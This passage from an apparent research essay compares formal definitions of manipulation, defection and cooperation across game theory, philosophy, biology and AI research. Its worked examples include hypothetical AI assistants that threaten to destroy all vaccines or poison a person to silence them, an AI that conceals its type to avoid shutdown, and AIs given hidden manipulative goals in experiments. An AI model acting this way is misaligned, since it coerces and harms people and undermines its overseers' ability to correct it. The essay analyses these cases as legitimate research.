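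The same problem arises with two swindlers, each ready to take a target's savings if the other does not. Suppose each swindler's only alternative is to hold back. If one held back, the other would take the money, so neither lowers the target's utility by taking it rather than holding back. Neither therefore has a manipulation incentive under Ward's definition. But if we hold fixed that the other swindler took nothing, whoever took the money caused the loss.

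This causal definition still needs a baseline, which Beckers and colleagues call the default utility. In another of their examples, a self-driving car swerves into a safety fence to avoid a stationary car, and its driver, Bob, is hurt. He would have been hurt much worse if the car had done nothing, but he replies that if it had alerted him, he could have steered around the obstacle unhurt. Like the saver, he is better off than under one alternative and worse off than under another. Beckers and colleagues consider it a strength of their definition that people can disagree about the default. For example, people who disagree about whether a doctor harms a patient by ending the patient's life may really disagree about the default. We agree that this makes the dispute clearer, but someone still has to choose the default.

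### Does the definition cover almost all communication?

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah raised a different objection in a comment on the April 2022 post about the work of Ward and colleagues. He argued that any solution needs a way to tell manipulation from everything else, and that a first guess, "affecting the human's brain", would rule out all communication. Another commenter replied that Ward's definition avoids this by requiring the target's utility to fall, and Ward agreed.

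Shah objected that every action lowers someone's expected utility from the perspective of Omega, an imaginary being in decision theory that can predict what will happen. He conceded that the definition does not cover all communication with one person if we count only the effects on that person, but he thought it still covers almost all communication with groups.

Part of this objection depends on Omega's knowledge. Suppose a storm warning sends a million people home early, and a car hits one of them on the way. Omega knew about the car, so from its perspective the warning lowered that person's expected utility. But the expected utilities in Ward's definition come from the game's probabilities, not from perfect foresight. If nobody could have predicted the accident, the warning raised everyone's expected utility, including the victim's.

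The objection is stronger when the sender can predict who will lose. Suppose a health agency advises a hundred people to take a daily pill. Ninety gain 2 each in utility, and the other ten lose 3 because they take another medicine that reacts badly with the pill. The agency knows about the reaction but leaves it out to keep the message short. The ten have lower expected utility than if the agency had said nothing, so the agency has a manipulation incentive over each of them. Most people would call the agency careless, but few would say it had manipulated anyone.

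One fix is to judge the message separately for each named target, as the formal definition already does. The agency then counts as manipulating ten people and cooperating with ninety. This is consistent, but it is little help to anyone building an AI that never manipulates people, because such an AI could hardly publish anything.

We could instead add up everyone's gains and losses, perhaps with weights. The pill message gives a total gain of 180 − 30 = 150, so it would count as cooperation. But a lie that lowers one person's utility by 10 and raises eleven other people's by 1 each would also count as cooperation. Adding utilities also requires a common unit for different people.

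A third option is to count only the losses the manipulator intends. The health agency is then not a manipulator, but neither are most swindlers, who want their victims' money and would not mind if the victims ended up better off. If we require only that the manipulator intends to change the target's action, the swindlers count as manipulators again, but so does the agency, since it wants all hundred people to take the pill. Intent is also hard to establish in an AI. Carroll and colleagues report that researchers have not agreed on how to define or measure it.

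We think the best of these repairs is to judge each target separately, because that shows who loses and by how much. Whether the sender should have sent the message is a separate question.

### Can manipulation leave the target better off?

Suppose a woman tells her brother, falsely, that a doctor saw early signs of lung disease on his X-ray. He stops smoking and gains ten healthy years. His utility is higher than if she had said nothing, so under Ward's definition she has cooperated with him. Most people would say she manipulated him for his own good.

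This example is consistent with the theorem that truth gives the target the highest expected utility, because the theorem assumes that the target plays a best response. The brother does not play a best response if he would rather be healthy than smoke, knows the risks, and smokes anyway. The truth has failed to change his behaviour, so a lie can help him. Beneficial tricks like this one work on people who do not always act on their own preferences.

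Philosophers generally accept that such cases exist. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026), few if any of them argue that manipulation is wrong only when and because it harms the target. In one of its examples, a woman has freely decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and a friend uses a manipulative tactic to stop her. This may be the right thing to do, but it would still have been better to find an honest way to help her.

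The entry also discusses nudges, which are small changes to how someone presents a choice. For example, some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to choose an operation described as having a "90% survival rate" than one described as having a "10% fatality rate". People disagree about whether a surgeon who uses this effect is manipulating the patient, and showing that the operation benefited the patient does not settle the question.

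A defender of the utility definition could reply that the brother also values making up his own mind. Suppose better health raises his utility by 10 and losing control over his decision lowers it by 4. He still gains 6, so the lie still counts as cooperation under the definition. If the health gain were worth only 3, he would lose 1 overall, and the lie would count as manipulation. Yet his sister did the same thing to his mind in both cases. Adding autonomy to the utility function accounts for the utility he loses with it, but does not explain why we would call both lies manipulation.

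Sometimes manipulation leaves the target's utility unchanged. In an example from *An Elusive Concept* (Cohen 2025), Gabby is indifferent between options A and D, and Daphne wants her to choose D. Daphne persuades her to choose B, waits until Gabby is used to it, then persuades her to move to C and later to D. Each argument is reasonable, and Gabby never learns that there was a plan. Cohen thinks Daphne has clearly manipulated her. But since A and D are equally good for Gabby, under the utility definition Daphne has neither manipulated her nor cooperated with her.

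### Does harmful influence have to be manipulation?

An honest business can have a manipulation incentive. Suppose an old bakery earns 10 a day. A new one opens across the street with lower prices and earns 6. The old bakery cuts its prices to keep some customers and earns 4. If the newcomer had stayed away, it would have earned nothing, and the old bakery would have kept its prices and its profit of 10. The newcomer has influenced the old bakery's decision and left it worse off, which is enough for a manipulation incentive. The customers are better off, so the newcomer also has a cooperation incentive over them.

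One solution could be to count only the loss caused by the target's change of action. Suppose the old bakery would have earned 2 if it had kept its prices after the newcomer opened. Cutting them raised its profit to 4, so its loss came from the new competition. Under this narrower definition, the newcomer has not manipulated the old bakery.

But the narrower reading also excludes threats. Once the mugger has made the threat, handing over the wallet is the best thing the man can do. The threat harms him, but his change of action helps him. The same is true of the person who keeps quiet in the vaccine game to stop someone from destroying all the vaccines. The narrower reading therefore cannot exclude honest competition without also excluding the case Ward designed the definition for.

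Honest news can also lower utility. Suppose a doctor tells a patient that she has an untreatable illness. She puts her affairs in order, which raises her utility by 1, but the distress lowers it by 4. If the doctor would have got into trouble for keeping quiet, the doctor has a manipulation incentive. Knowing more leaves the patient worse off because the news hurts her directly, not just through her choices. If her utility instead measures how well her choices fit the facts, or if she would always rather know the truth, the news can raise it.

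In a game like chess, the players' interests are completely opposed, and a good player constantly forces the opponent into replies that lower the opponent's chances. The definition counts this as manipulation, even if both players enjoy the game and follow the rules.

### Reason, trickery and pressure

Most philosophers define manipulation by how the influence works. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sorts their accounts into three rough groups.

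On the first kind of account, manipulation bypasses the target's reason. Subliminal advertising would do this if it worked as people imagine, but few everyday tactics bypass reason completely. A looser version covers any influence the target does not notice. This fits hidden framing effects but not nagging or guilt trips, which the target usually notices. An even looser version covers any influence that does not appeal to reason, but that would count dressing well for a date as manipulation.

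Other philosophers treat manipulation as a form of trickery. The manipulator gets the target to adopt a faulty mental state, such as a false belief, an unjustified fear or excessive guilt, as Iago does to Othello. Anne Barnhill's version is the closest to the utility definition because she adds that the fault is typically or probably not in the target's self-interest. But the trickery account does not explain peer pressure or emotional blackmail, since the target may understand exactly what is happening.

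A third group of accounts covers these cases by treating manipulation as pressure too weak to be coercion. In an early example, a doctor makes clear that they will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient is not persuaded but takes the drug to stay on good terms with the doctor.

*Pressure, trickery, and a unified account of manipulation* (2020) points out that accounts based on trickery and those based on pressure each fit only some of the clear cases. Robert Noggle's "Mistake Account" of 2025 tries to combine them by holding that manipulation works by getting the target to make a mistake. A target who falls for a trick adopts a faulty belief, desire or emotion, while one who gives in to pressure acts against their own better judgement.

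Cohen argues that mistakes are neither necessary nor sufficient for manipulation. Gabby reaches D without making any. Teachers often give beginners simplified explanations that are strictly false, but we do not usually call this manipulation. The utility definition handles the teachers better, since their students benefit.

Cohen also discusses James, who will inherit money when his cousin Jacques dies. Jacques believes in God and thinks life would not be worth living without God. James presents the best arguments against God's existence, hoping that Jacques will kill himself, and Jacques does. The arguments engage Jacques's reason rather than bypass it. If utility measures how well Jacques's life goes, James has lowered it. If it measures how well Jacques's own preferences are satisfied, and God does not exist, James has raised it, because Jacques would rather die than live in a world without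 God. The verdict depends on what utility measures as well as on the baseline.

Cohen concludes that neither the process nor the outcome of an influence is enough to define manipulation, and that requiring both would exclude too many cases. He thinks people need a practical understanding of manipulation before they can apply any of the definitions. Other philosophers are less interested in a definition. Barnhill has argued that, for many practical purposes, we can instead ask what exactly troubles us about a particular influence and whether that is a real problem.

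### Definitions for AI systems

AI researchers need something they can test. Kenton, Everitt and colleagues (2021), in *Alignment of Language Agents*, combined the philosophical accounts into a definition for AI systems that act by producing text. Such a system manipulates a person if the person responds to it in a way that benefits the system, and if the response has at least one of these causes:

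- the system has bypassed the person's rational deliberation
- the person has adopted a faulty mental state
- the person is under pressure because the system will impose a cost if they do not do what it says.

Kenton and colleagues' definition requires a benefit to the system, measured by its training objective, which separates manipulation from random error. It does not require that the person lose anything or that the system intend anything. They admit that the definition is broad and may cover graphic pictures of the damage from smoking, jokes that briefly mislead people and stories that play on the emotions. They accept this because, for safety, they would rather know about all such behaviour, even when it helps people.

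The 2021 definition is narrower than Ward's in one respect, because it requires the manipulator to benefit. The AI that gives a diamond's location in unusable coordinates gains nothing from the human's guess, so it does not manipulate the human under this definition.

Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably has to be covert. They regard influence that people know about as persuasion if those people agree to it and as coercion if they don't. Requiring covertness would exclude the threat in the vaccine game. Carroll and colleagues do not treat harm as a simple test, because in realistic cases people will disagree about which changes in beliefs and preferences are harmful. But it is no better to ignore harm and count all intentional influence as manipulation. A system that chooses maths exercises, for example, is supposed to change what students believe.

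In 2023, Ward and several co-authors also gave "intentional and covert influence" as one definition of manipulation. This definition does not mention the target's utility. Under it, the sister's lie about the X-ray is manipulation, but the mugger's threat and the new bakery's prices are not.

More recent work still focuses mostly on process. In the International AI Safety Report, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe manipulation as influencing someone to achieve a goal without their full awareness or understanding. They contrast it with rational persuasion, which uses honest arguments, but say that researchers disagree about where to draw the line. In one experiment they cite, people's belief in a conspiracy theory fell by 16.5 percentage points after three rounds of conversation with an AI, and the effect was still there two months later. Bengio and colleagues call this arguably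 beneficial persuasion. Whether it was also manipulation depends on how the AI changed people's minds, so knowing whether the effect was good or bad is not enough to identify manipulation.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* separates two kinds of harm. Manipulation always involves process harm, because it undermines the target's ability to reason. It involves outcome harm only if it changes what the target believes or does in a way that is bad for the target. By contrast, the European Union's AI Act bans subliminal techniques and the exploitation of people's vulnerabilities only when they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. The Act requires both a certain kind of process and actual or likely harm, while Ward's definition requires only a bad outcome.

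The 2026 evaluation measured process and effect separately in nine experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants discussed public policy, finance or health with an AI that had a hidden goal, while a control group read information cards instead. The researchers told the AI to use particular manipulative tactics in some conversations and gave it only the goal in others. How often the AI used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict how likely people were to change their beliefs or behaviour, so counting tactics is a poor substitute for measuring effects. The experiments did not test the utility clause directly, because a person who changes their mind may be better or worse off.

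### What if the influence changes what the target wants?

So far, the target has had one utility function. But influence can change people's preferences as well as their actions. Suppose a man likes to read in the evenings. A video app recommends clips that gradually change his tastes, and he ends up watching videos every night. His old and new preferences are:

| | Reading | Watching videos |
|---|---|---|
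| Old preferences | 8 | 3 |
| New preferences | 2 | 7 |

The app has lowered his utility from 8 to 3 by his old preferences, which counts as manipulation, but raised it from 2 to 7 by his new ones, which counts as cooperation.

Always using people's old preferences might protect them, but it would also count some teachers as manipulators. The same numbers could apply to a teenager who hates music until a teacher gets her to love it, and by her old preferences, that teacher manipulated her. If we always use the new preferences, any manipulator who changes people thoroughly enough counts as a cooperator. Comparing the man's original 8 with his new 7 doesn't work either, because his old and new preferences may not use the same scale, just as two different people's utilities may not.

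Carroll and colleagues suggest asking people what they want to want. A website could ask users how much time they would like to spend on it next month, and take the answer into account. After a change, it could ask whether they approve of it. The man might say beforehand that he wants to keep reading, while the teenager might say that she would like to enjoy music more. Unlike their utilities, these answers would distinguish the two cases. But companies may not want to respect answers that cost them money, some wishes may be wrong to respect, and people whose tastes have changed may approve simply because of the change, so someone still has to decide how much each answer counts.

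### When the utility definition is useful

The utility definition has advantages over its rivals. It is simple, and once someone has chosen a baseline, anyone with a model of the game can compute whether the target loses and by how much. They don't need to decide whether an AI has intentions, or find out what the target believes or notices. The same calculation works for people, companies and programs. The definition also covers harm that some other definitions miss, such as open threats and useless answers from a system that doesn't care about the user.

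The lower-utility definition works best with one named target, stable preferences and an agreed baseline, as in the vaccine game. Even then, we think "harmful influence" would be a better name for what it measures. The word "manipulation" suggests a complaint about how someone influenced the target, and we cannot tell from utilities alone whether that complaint is fair.

The table compares four definitions as applied to people, firms and AI systems. The baseline for the utility definition is no influence unless the table lists a different one.

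| Case | Lower utility | Kenton and colleagues | Mistake Account | Intentional and covert influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An adviser recommends the high-commission fund | Cooperation; manipulation compared with the best advice | Manipulation if the saver wrongly thinks it is the best fund | Manipulation if the saver wrongly thinks it is the best fund | Manipulation if the adviser hides the commission |
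| A woman lies to make her brother stop smoking | Cooperation | Manipulation if she benefits | Manipulation | Manipulation |
| A new bakery makes an old one cut its prices | Manipulation of the old bakery | Not manipulation | Not manipulation | Not manipulation |
| An assistant openly threatens to destroy all the vaccines | Manipulation | Manipulation | Probably not, since giving in is no mistake | Not manipulation |
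| An AI gives a location that the human cannot use | Manipulation compared with a plain answer | Not manipulation, since the AI gains nothing from the guess | Not manipulation | Not manipulation |
| A teenager nags a parent into buying a phone | Manipulation if the parent ends up worse off | Manipulation | Manipulation if the parent acts against their better judgement | Not manipulation |

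## Is helping another agent the same as serving the group?

Ward's definition is based on how influence affects one target, but many game theorists and AI researchers judge an action by its effect on everyone's total payoff. They do this in different ways. Peña and Nöldeke, in *Cooperative Dilemmas with Binary Actions and Multiple Players*, note "surprisingly little consensus" about what "cooperation" means mathematically, even in games as simple as the prisoner's dilemma.

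### Turner's definition of defection

The AI safety researcher Alex Turner proposed a formal definition of defection in a 2020 post, *What counts as defection?* Informally, a player defects by gaining at the group's expense. Let *s* be a strategy profile, which is a set of strategies with one for each player. Player *i*'s strategy is *sᵢ*, and everyone else's strategies are *s*₋*ᵢ*. *Pⱼ* is player *j*'s expected payoff, and *αⱼ* is a weight of zero or more on that payoff. Player *i*'s action *a* is a defection against *s* if it meets two conditions:

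1. Personal gain: *Pᵢ*(*a*, *s*₋*ᵢ*) > *Pᵢ*(*sᵢ*, *s*₋*ᵢ*)
2. Social loss: Σ*ⱼ* *αⱼPⱼ*(*a*, *s*₋*ᵢ*) < Σ*ⱼ* *αⱼPⱼ*(*sᵢ*, *s*₋*ᵢ*)

Both conditions compare the results at the baseline profile *s* with the results after one player switches while the others keep their strategies. When Rosa and Carl both cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, they get 3 each. If Rosa switches, she gets 4 and Carl gets 0. Her switch is a defection under equal weights because she gains while the total falls from 6 to 4.

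Turner defines cooperation as keeping to a strategy profile despite an opportunity to defect. Rosa and Carl cooperate in this sense if they stay at 3 each.

In a constant-sum game, the payoffs always add up to the same number, so with equal weights no action can lower the total, and defection is impossible. Defection is also impossible in a common-payoff game, because everyone gets the same payoff and an action that benefits one player benefits them all. Turner credits the AI researcher Joel Leibo with the remark that these two results match the proverb "all's fair in love and war".

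The first result holds only if the players' payoffs are weighted equally. Suppose Rosa wins 10 from Carl at poker. The unweighted total stays the same, but if Carl's payoff counts double, the weighted total falls by 10 and her winning play becomes a defection.

Players also have no opportunity to defect against a Nash equilibrium, because none of them can gain by switching alone. So in the prisoner's dilemma, once Rosa and Carl are both choosing the action labelled "defect", neither can defect in Turner's sense.

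The label and the formula can give different results in other cases. If a lone defector got 8 instead of 4, the game would still be a prisoner's dilemma. Rosa's switch from mutual cooperation would raise the total from 6 to 8, so exploiting Carl would not be a defection under the formula. But if Carl were already exploiting her, switching to protect herself would be a defection, because it would raise her payoff from 0 to 1 and lower the total from 8 to 2.

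When players are unsure what the others will do, whether a move is a defection depends on probabilities. In the stag hunt, suppose Rosa hunts stag with probability *p*. If *p* is below one half, Carl gains by switching from stag to hare, but his switch lowers the total unless *p* is zero. The switch is therefore a defection whenever Rosa might hunt stag but probably won't.

An action can count as a defection over only a very narrow range of probabilities. In the game of chicken, two drivers head straight for each other. A driver who turns gets 0, one who goes ahead gets 1 if the other turns, and both get −10 if they crash. Suppose Carl turns with probability *p*. Going ahead instead of turning raises Rosa's expected payoff when *p* is above 10/11 and lowers the expected total when *p* is below 21/22. It is therefore a defection only when *p* is between about 0.909 and 0.955. Above that range,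 Rosa's expected gain exceeds Carl's expected loss.

### Does defection mean breaking a promise?

In ordinary English, to defect is to desert a cause or fail in a duty. Some commenters on Turner's post thought the formal definition would mislead people because it leaves this out. Suppose a group agrees that nobody will take any of a shared resource, but one member then divides it equally among them. If everyone gains, this cannot be a defection under Turner's definition. One commenter still considered it a defection because it broke the agreement.

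Another commenter described an experiment in which two people repeatedly played a prisoner's dilemma with unequal payoffs. The player who earned less from mutual cooperation thought it fair to defect occasionally to even out the payoffs. The other player thought they should both always cooperate, and defected to punish him. The players disagreed about how to divide the gains, and the commenter doubted that "defection" described the first player's behaviour well.

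This commenter preferred to ask whether players are trying to reach the Pareto frontier, which is the set of outcomes where nobody can gain unless someone else loses. That test does not require adding up different people's utilities. Turner replied that the test misses the standard case. When Rosa exploits Carl, the outcome is on the Pareto frontier, because any other outcome would give her less than 4.

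Turner also replied that the definition was meant to describe behaviour, not prescribe it, and showed no interest in a definition under which defecting in the prisoner's dilemma doesn't count as defection. This is a reasonable answer to the complaint about duty, as long as nobody treats the label as an accusation. It is a weaker answer to the commenters who asked where the weights come from. Turner's definition takes them as given, perhaps from a social agreement or from bargaining. But a player who can choose the weights can stop any of their own defections from counting as defection by claiming that their gains matter more.

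### Manipulation without defection, and defection without manipulation

Ward's incentives exist only at a Nash equilibrium, where Turner's definition allows no defection. To compare the two definitions, we can treat the worse alternative policy as the starting point and ask whether switching to the equilibrium policy is a defection.

In the prisoner's dilemma, Rosa's switch from cooperating to defecting lowers Carl's utility by 3 and counts as a defection. But Carl chooses without seeing what she does, and defecting is his best response to anything she might do. None of her policies would change his action, so although she harms him directly, she has no influence incentive and therefore no manipulation incentive.

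The results are reversed in the shutdown game. If the AI reveals its type, it and the human each have an expected utility of 1. If it always helps, its expected utility is 10 and the human's is 0. Always helping lowers the human's expected utility, so the AI has a manipulation incentive. But it also raises the total from 2 to 10, so with equal weights the switch is not a defection.

The second verdict depends on comparing the human's utility with the AI's. If the human's utility has weight *w* and the AI's has weight 1, the switch changes the total from 1 + *w* to 10, so it is a defection if *w* is above 9. Dividing all the AI's payoffs by 20, which changes only their unit, also makes the switch a defection, because the unweighted total then falls from 1.05 to 0.5. The manipulation verdict stays the same in both cases.

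The adviser and the saver supply the other two combinations. Each pair of payoffs below begins with the agent that switches.

| Switch | Payoffs before | Payoffs after | Ward's definition | Turner's definition, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rosa defects instead of cooperating | 3, 3 | 4, 0 | Neither | Defection |
| The AI always helps instead of revealing its type | 1, 1 | 10, 0 | Manipulation | Not defection |
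| The adviser recommends the high-commission fund instead of the best one | 1, 10 | 3, 7 | Manipulation | Defection |
| The adviser recommends the high-commission fund instead of staying silent | 0, 5 | 3, 7 | Cooperation | Not defection |

Bluffing in the war game is one borderline case. The signaller gains 0.1 and the target loses 0.1, so the bluff becomes a defection as soon as the target's utility has slightly more weight than the signaller's.

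### The biologists' four categories

Biologists have a way to classify social behaviour without adding anything up. They record the effect on the individual that acts and the effect on the recipient separately. West, Griffin and Gardner (2007), in *Social semantics*, set out a version of the scheme that William Hamilton introduced in 1964:

| | Recipient gains | Recipient loses |
|---|---|---|
| Actor gains | Mutual benefit | Selfishness |
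| Actor loses | Altruism | Spite |

Hamilton named altruism and selfishness in 1964 and spite in 1970. West and colleagues suggested "mutual benefit" for the remaining case because biologists already used "cooperation" and "mutualism" in several other ways.

Gains and losses here are absolute changes in the number of surviving offspring an individual has over its lifetime, not changes relative to its neighbours. Suppose an action lowers an animal's own total by 2 but produces a benefit of 6, which the animal shares equally with a partner. The animal gains 1 and the partner gains 3. West and colleagues would class this as mutual benefit, because the animal is better off than if it had done nothing. Some biologists would call the behaviour "weakly altruistic", because the animal gains less than its partner.

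Ward's two incentives fit in the top row. An agent has an influence incentive only if some alternative policy would have been worse for it while the others kept their policies, so by this measure the agent always gains. A manipulation incentive is therefore a form of selfishness, and a cooperation incentive a form of mutual benefit. The bottom row is empty because an agent playing a best response never gives up utility. Such an agent can still give up money or offspring. A mother who skips meals to feed her child loses food, but her utility may be higher because she cares about the child.

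The placement is less clear once we count the target's response. Suppose Rosa and Carl are both hunting hare, for 1 each. If Rosa hunted stag while Carl kept to hare, she would get 0, so hunting hare is her best response. But Carl's best response to a stag hunter is to hunt stag too, and then both would get 3. Under the reconstructed formula, Rosa has a manipulation incentive because hunting stag, the worse policy for her if Carl keeps to hare, would have changed his best response and raised his utility from 1 to 3. Once his response is included, hunting hare also leaves her 2 worse off than hunting stag, which puts her in the box for spite.

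This description is wrong for Rosa, who is only playing it safe. The formula fails because it lets Carl respond to a choice he cannot see. Pfeffer and Gal's older pattern requires a path from the manipulator's decision to the target's, and adding that requirement would exclude this case. Indirect effects also matter in biology. *How to make an inclusive-fitness model* warns that one of its equations may not be enough to classify a trait, and that researchers may have to examine the net effects on individuals, including secondary changes.

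West and colleagues also count a behaviour as cooperation only if natural selection favours it at least partly because it benefits the recipient. An elephant's dung feeds dung beetles, but the elephant produces it to get rid of waste, so producing it is not cooperation. If one species of bacteria happens to feed on another's waste, this is mutual benefit but not cooperation. It becomes cooperation if the species producing the waste evolves to produce more of it because the other species gives something back.

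Ward's cooperation incentive has no such condition, so it can include accidental help. The biologists' distinction is useful to an engineer who wants to know whether help will continue when circumstances change, since the elephant, for example, would not produce more dung in response to the beetles' hunger.

*Resolving selfish and spiteful interdependent conflict* also applies the four boxes outside evolution, to learning and rational decisions, where each actor perceives a stake in the recipient's welfare. An actor will accept a loss to help the recipient if that perceived stake is positive and large enough, or to harm the recipient if it is negative enough. Conflict can therefore arise because someone misjudges their stake, and correcting the mistake may end it.

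### Joint welfare in cooperative AI research

Cooperative AI studies how people and AI systems can work together when their goals differ. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) defines it as AI research that tries to help people and machines find ways to improve their joint welfare. The paper treats the agents' preferences as given and leaves the problem of making an AI want what its user wants largely to alignment research.

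Researchers usually measure joint welfare by adding up everyone's rewards, as in *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (2026). In *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026), the cooperative strategies are those that maximise this total. The same paper uses the price of anarchy, which is the ratio of the welfare players could achieve by coordinating to the welfare they get when each plays rationally alone. For Rosa and Carl, it is 6 divided by 2, or 3.

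*Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) also mentions an alternative to the sum, the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the players' gains over what they would get without an agreement. Suppose both players in the shutdown game would get 0 without an agreement. The product is 1 × 1 = 1 if the AI reveals its type and 10 × 0 = 0 if it always helps, so revealing is now better for the group. Changing the unit of the AI's utility cannot reverse this, so the players' utilities don't need a common unit. But someone still has to decide what would happen without an agreement, which is another choice of baseline.

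Group definitions also allow for degrees of cooperation. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, use three conditions to define a social dilemma:

- The total reward is higher whenever an agent cooperates, whatever the others do.
- For each agent, there is at least one situation in which it does better by defecting.
- Every agent prefers mutual cooperation to mutual defection.

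The agents then share their rewards, each keeping a proportion *s* and dividing the rest equally among the others. The self-interest level is the largest proportion they can keep while all still preferring to cooperate. If Carl cooperates, Rosa gets 3 by cooperating and 4*s* by defecting. If he defects, she gets 4 − 4*s* by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Cooperating is better in both cases when *s* is below three quarters, so the players have to give each other just over a quarter of what they earn.

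Willis and colleagues estimated this level for more complicated games by training AI agents. In one game, agents pick apples that grow back more slowly as fewer remain. Whoever picks an apple gets all of the benefit, but the slower growth leaves fewer apples for everyone. Groups of two to four agents did well. In groups of five to seven, the agents ate everything so quickly that nothing grew back.

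Sharing rewards can help the group, but agents may have to share a lot. In one of the seven-agent apple games, the total reward averaged 295 when agents kept 33% of their own reward and 540 when they kept 29%.

Cooperative AI researchers and Turner disagree about whether cooperation is possible in games where everyone has the same payoff. Turner's kind of cooperation cannot occur in these games because they offer no opportunity for defection. Dafoe and colleagues count them as one of the two kinds of game in which cooperation is possible, along with mixed-motive games.

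The joint-welfare definition is more useful here, because agents with the same goal can still fail. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, trained one language model on American driving rules, which require drivers to pull over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian rules, which require them to pull over to the left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. Neither model gained at the other's expense, so the failure can't be called defection or selfishness.

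### One target or the whole group?

A pairwise definition suits questions about who has harmed whom. People who use an AI assistant want to know whether it leaves them worse off, and they can't tell that from a large gain for the company that runs it. Courts deciding on compensation also have to identify a victim and a loss. In the shutdown game, the total doesn't show that the human has lost everything they could have gained.

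A group definition is better for deciding which rules a population should have. Dafoe and colleagues call this the planner perspective and contrast it with the perspective of an individual pursuing its own goals. In the apple game with seven agents, a pairwise analysis would involve 42 combinations of actor and target. It could show that each agent slightly harms each of the others, but not how many apples the agents should pick. Hammond and colleagues describe a 2024 test in which groups of language models had to share resources such as a fishing lake. Even the most advanced models then available kept the resource from collapsing in only 54% of cases, a failure we can see only by looking at the whole group.

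*Cooperative Dilemmas in Rational Debate* (2025) offers a definition between the two. It extends Peña and Nöldeke's framework and requires both players to prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. A player must also never lose, and must sometimes gain, when the other player cooperates. Each condition compares two payoffs for the same player, so the players' payoffs don't need a common unit. In the prisoner's dilemma where a lone defector gets 8, cooperating meets these conditions even though exploiting a cooperator raises the total payoff. This definition suits symmetric games with two clear options, but it does not measure how much a group has lost.

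Anyone who uses a group definition has to decide who belongs to the group. Two shops that agree to keep their prices high help each other and raise their joint profit, but their customers lose. Hammond and colleagues call unwanted cooperation of this kind collusion. In the board game Diplomacy, players form alliances to conquer territory, and *Welfare Diplomacy* (2023) points out that even temporary cooperation between some players comes at the others' expense. The paper's version of the game is meant to reward cooperation among all the players. The Cooperative AI Foundation also warns that work on cooperative skills could give AI systems abilities they can use to harm others.

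The same problem arises in Turner's example of a spy who leaks secrets to Russia for personal gain. The spy defects against America, but one commenter noted that such a leak could benefit Russia and the rest of the world by more than it harms Americans. In that case, the leak would not be a defection if the group were the whole world and everyone were weighted equally.

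## When would an agent rather observe a target than manipulate it?

An agent that can influence someone's action can instead leave them alone and learn from their choice. Doing both is hard because an action the agent has dictated no longer shows what the person wanted. Ward and colleagues propose the principle that an agent will manipulate another agent's action if doing so is worth more than observing what that action would have been. If they are right, designers can discourage manipulation by making honest behaviour more useful to observe, even if manipulating people remains easy.

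### How the threat arises

In the vaccine game, Maya is the person on the manipulator's team and Tom is the person on the other team. Maya's utility is *θ*ₘ*N*₁ + (1 − *θ*ₘ)*N*₂, where *N*₁ and *N*₂ are the numbers of vaccines of each type, whichever assistant made them. Tom's utility has the same form, with his own weight *θ*ₜ.

As before, 50 of each is the best choice when *θ* lies between 4/9 and 5/9. That choice is worth 50 whatever *θ* is. 90 of type one are worth 90*θ*, which is less than 50 when *θ* is below 5/9, and 90 of type two are worth 90(1 − *θ*), which is less than 50 when *θ* is above 4/9.

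Maya and Tom say which type they prefer, but not how strongly. Suppose the assistants initially treat all values of *θ* as equally likely. An assistant whose user asks for type one expects *θ* to be about 3/4 and makes 90 of type one. An assistant that gets no request makes 50 of each.

Suppose *θ*ₘ is 0.9 and *θ*ₜ is 0.2. Maya's assistant makes 90 of type one, which are worth 81 to her and 18 to Tom. The rest depends on Tom:

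| What Tom does | What his assistant makes | Maya's utility | Tom's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for type two | 90 of type two | 81 + 9 = 90 | 18 + 72 = 90 |
| Keeps quiet | 50 of each | 81 + 50 = 131 | 18 + 50 = 68 |
| Speaks despite the threat | Nothing survives | 0 | 0 |

Maya gains 41 if Tom keeps quiet, so her assistant threatens to destroy all the vaccines if he speaks. Tom gets 68 by giving in and 0 by refusing, so he gives in, though he would have got 90 without the threat. The threat works only because the assistant can commit to it. Once Tom has spoken, Maya would lose 90 as well if the assistant destroyed the vaccines, so an assistant free to change its mind would not destroy them.

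Maya's assistant does not know either weight exactly when it makes the threat, so it has to go by averages. When the two people's preferences are unrelated, the vaccines Tom's assistant makes are worth an average of 45 to Maya if Tom speaks and 50 if he doesn't, so the threat gains her an average of 5. Her assistant loses no information by making the threat, because it cannot learn anything about her preference from Tom's.

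The threat comes from the 2022 conference abstract. In Ward's April 2022 post about the same game, the assistant instead poisons the other person, who then gives no feedback. Under a threat, Tom chooses to stay silent, so his silence is a best response and the formal definition of influence applies directly. Poison removes that choice, and it works even if the assistant cannot commit to anything.

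### The shared value prior

As a solution, Ward and colleagues propose the shared value prior, in which an AI is built to assume that different people have similar preferences. In the vaccine game, the AI assumes that *θ*ₘ and *θ*ₜ differ by less than a small number *ε*, which they set at 1/18 or less.

To see why, suppose Maya prefers type one and Tom prefers type two. Then *θ*ₘ is above 1/2 and *θ*ₜ is below it. If they differ by less than 1/18, *θ*ₘ must be below 1/2 + 1/18 = 5/9, and *θ*ₜ must be above 1/2 − 1/18 = 4/9. Both weights are in the range where 50 of each is best. With a looser prior this might not hold: if *ε* were 0.1, *θ*ₘ could be 0.58 and *θ*ₜ 0.49, and Maya would be better off with 90 of type one.

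Tom's statement is now useful to Maya's assistant. If he disagrees with her, the assistant learns that she is almost indifferent and makes 50 of each type instead of 90 of type one. It cannot learn this if it silences him. Ward and colleagues conclude that manipulation is no longer the best policy.

The conclusion is right on average, but mostly for a different reason. Suppose *θ*ₜ is equally likely to be anywhere within 1/18 of *θ*ₘ. Once Maya has asked for type one, Tom asks for type two less than 3% of the time. When he does, switching to 50 of each gains her at most 5. On average, what her assistant learns from Tom is worth only about 0.09.

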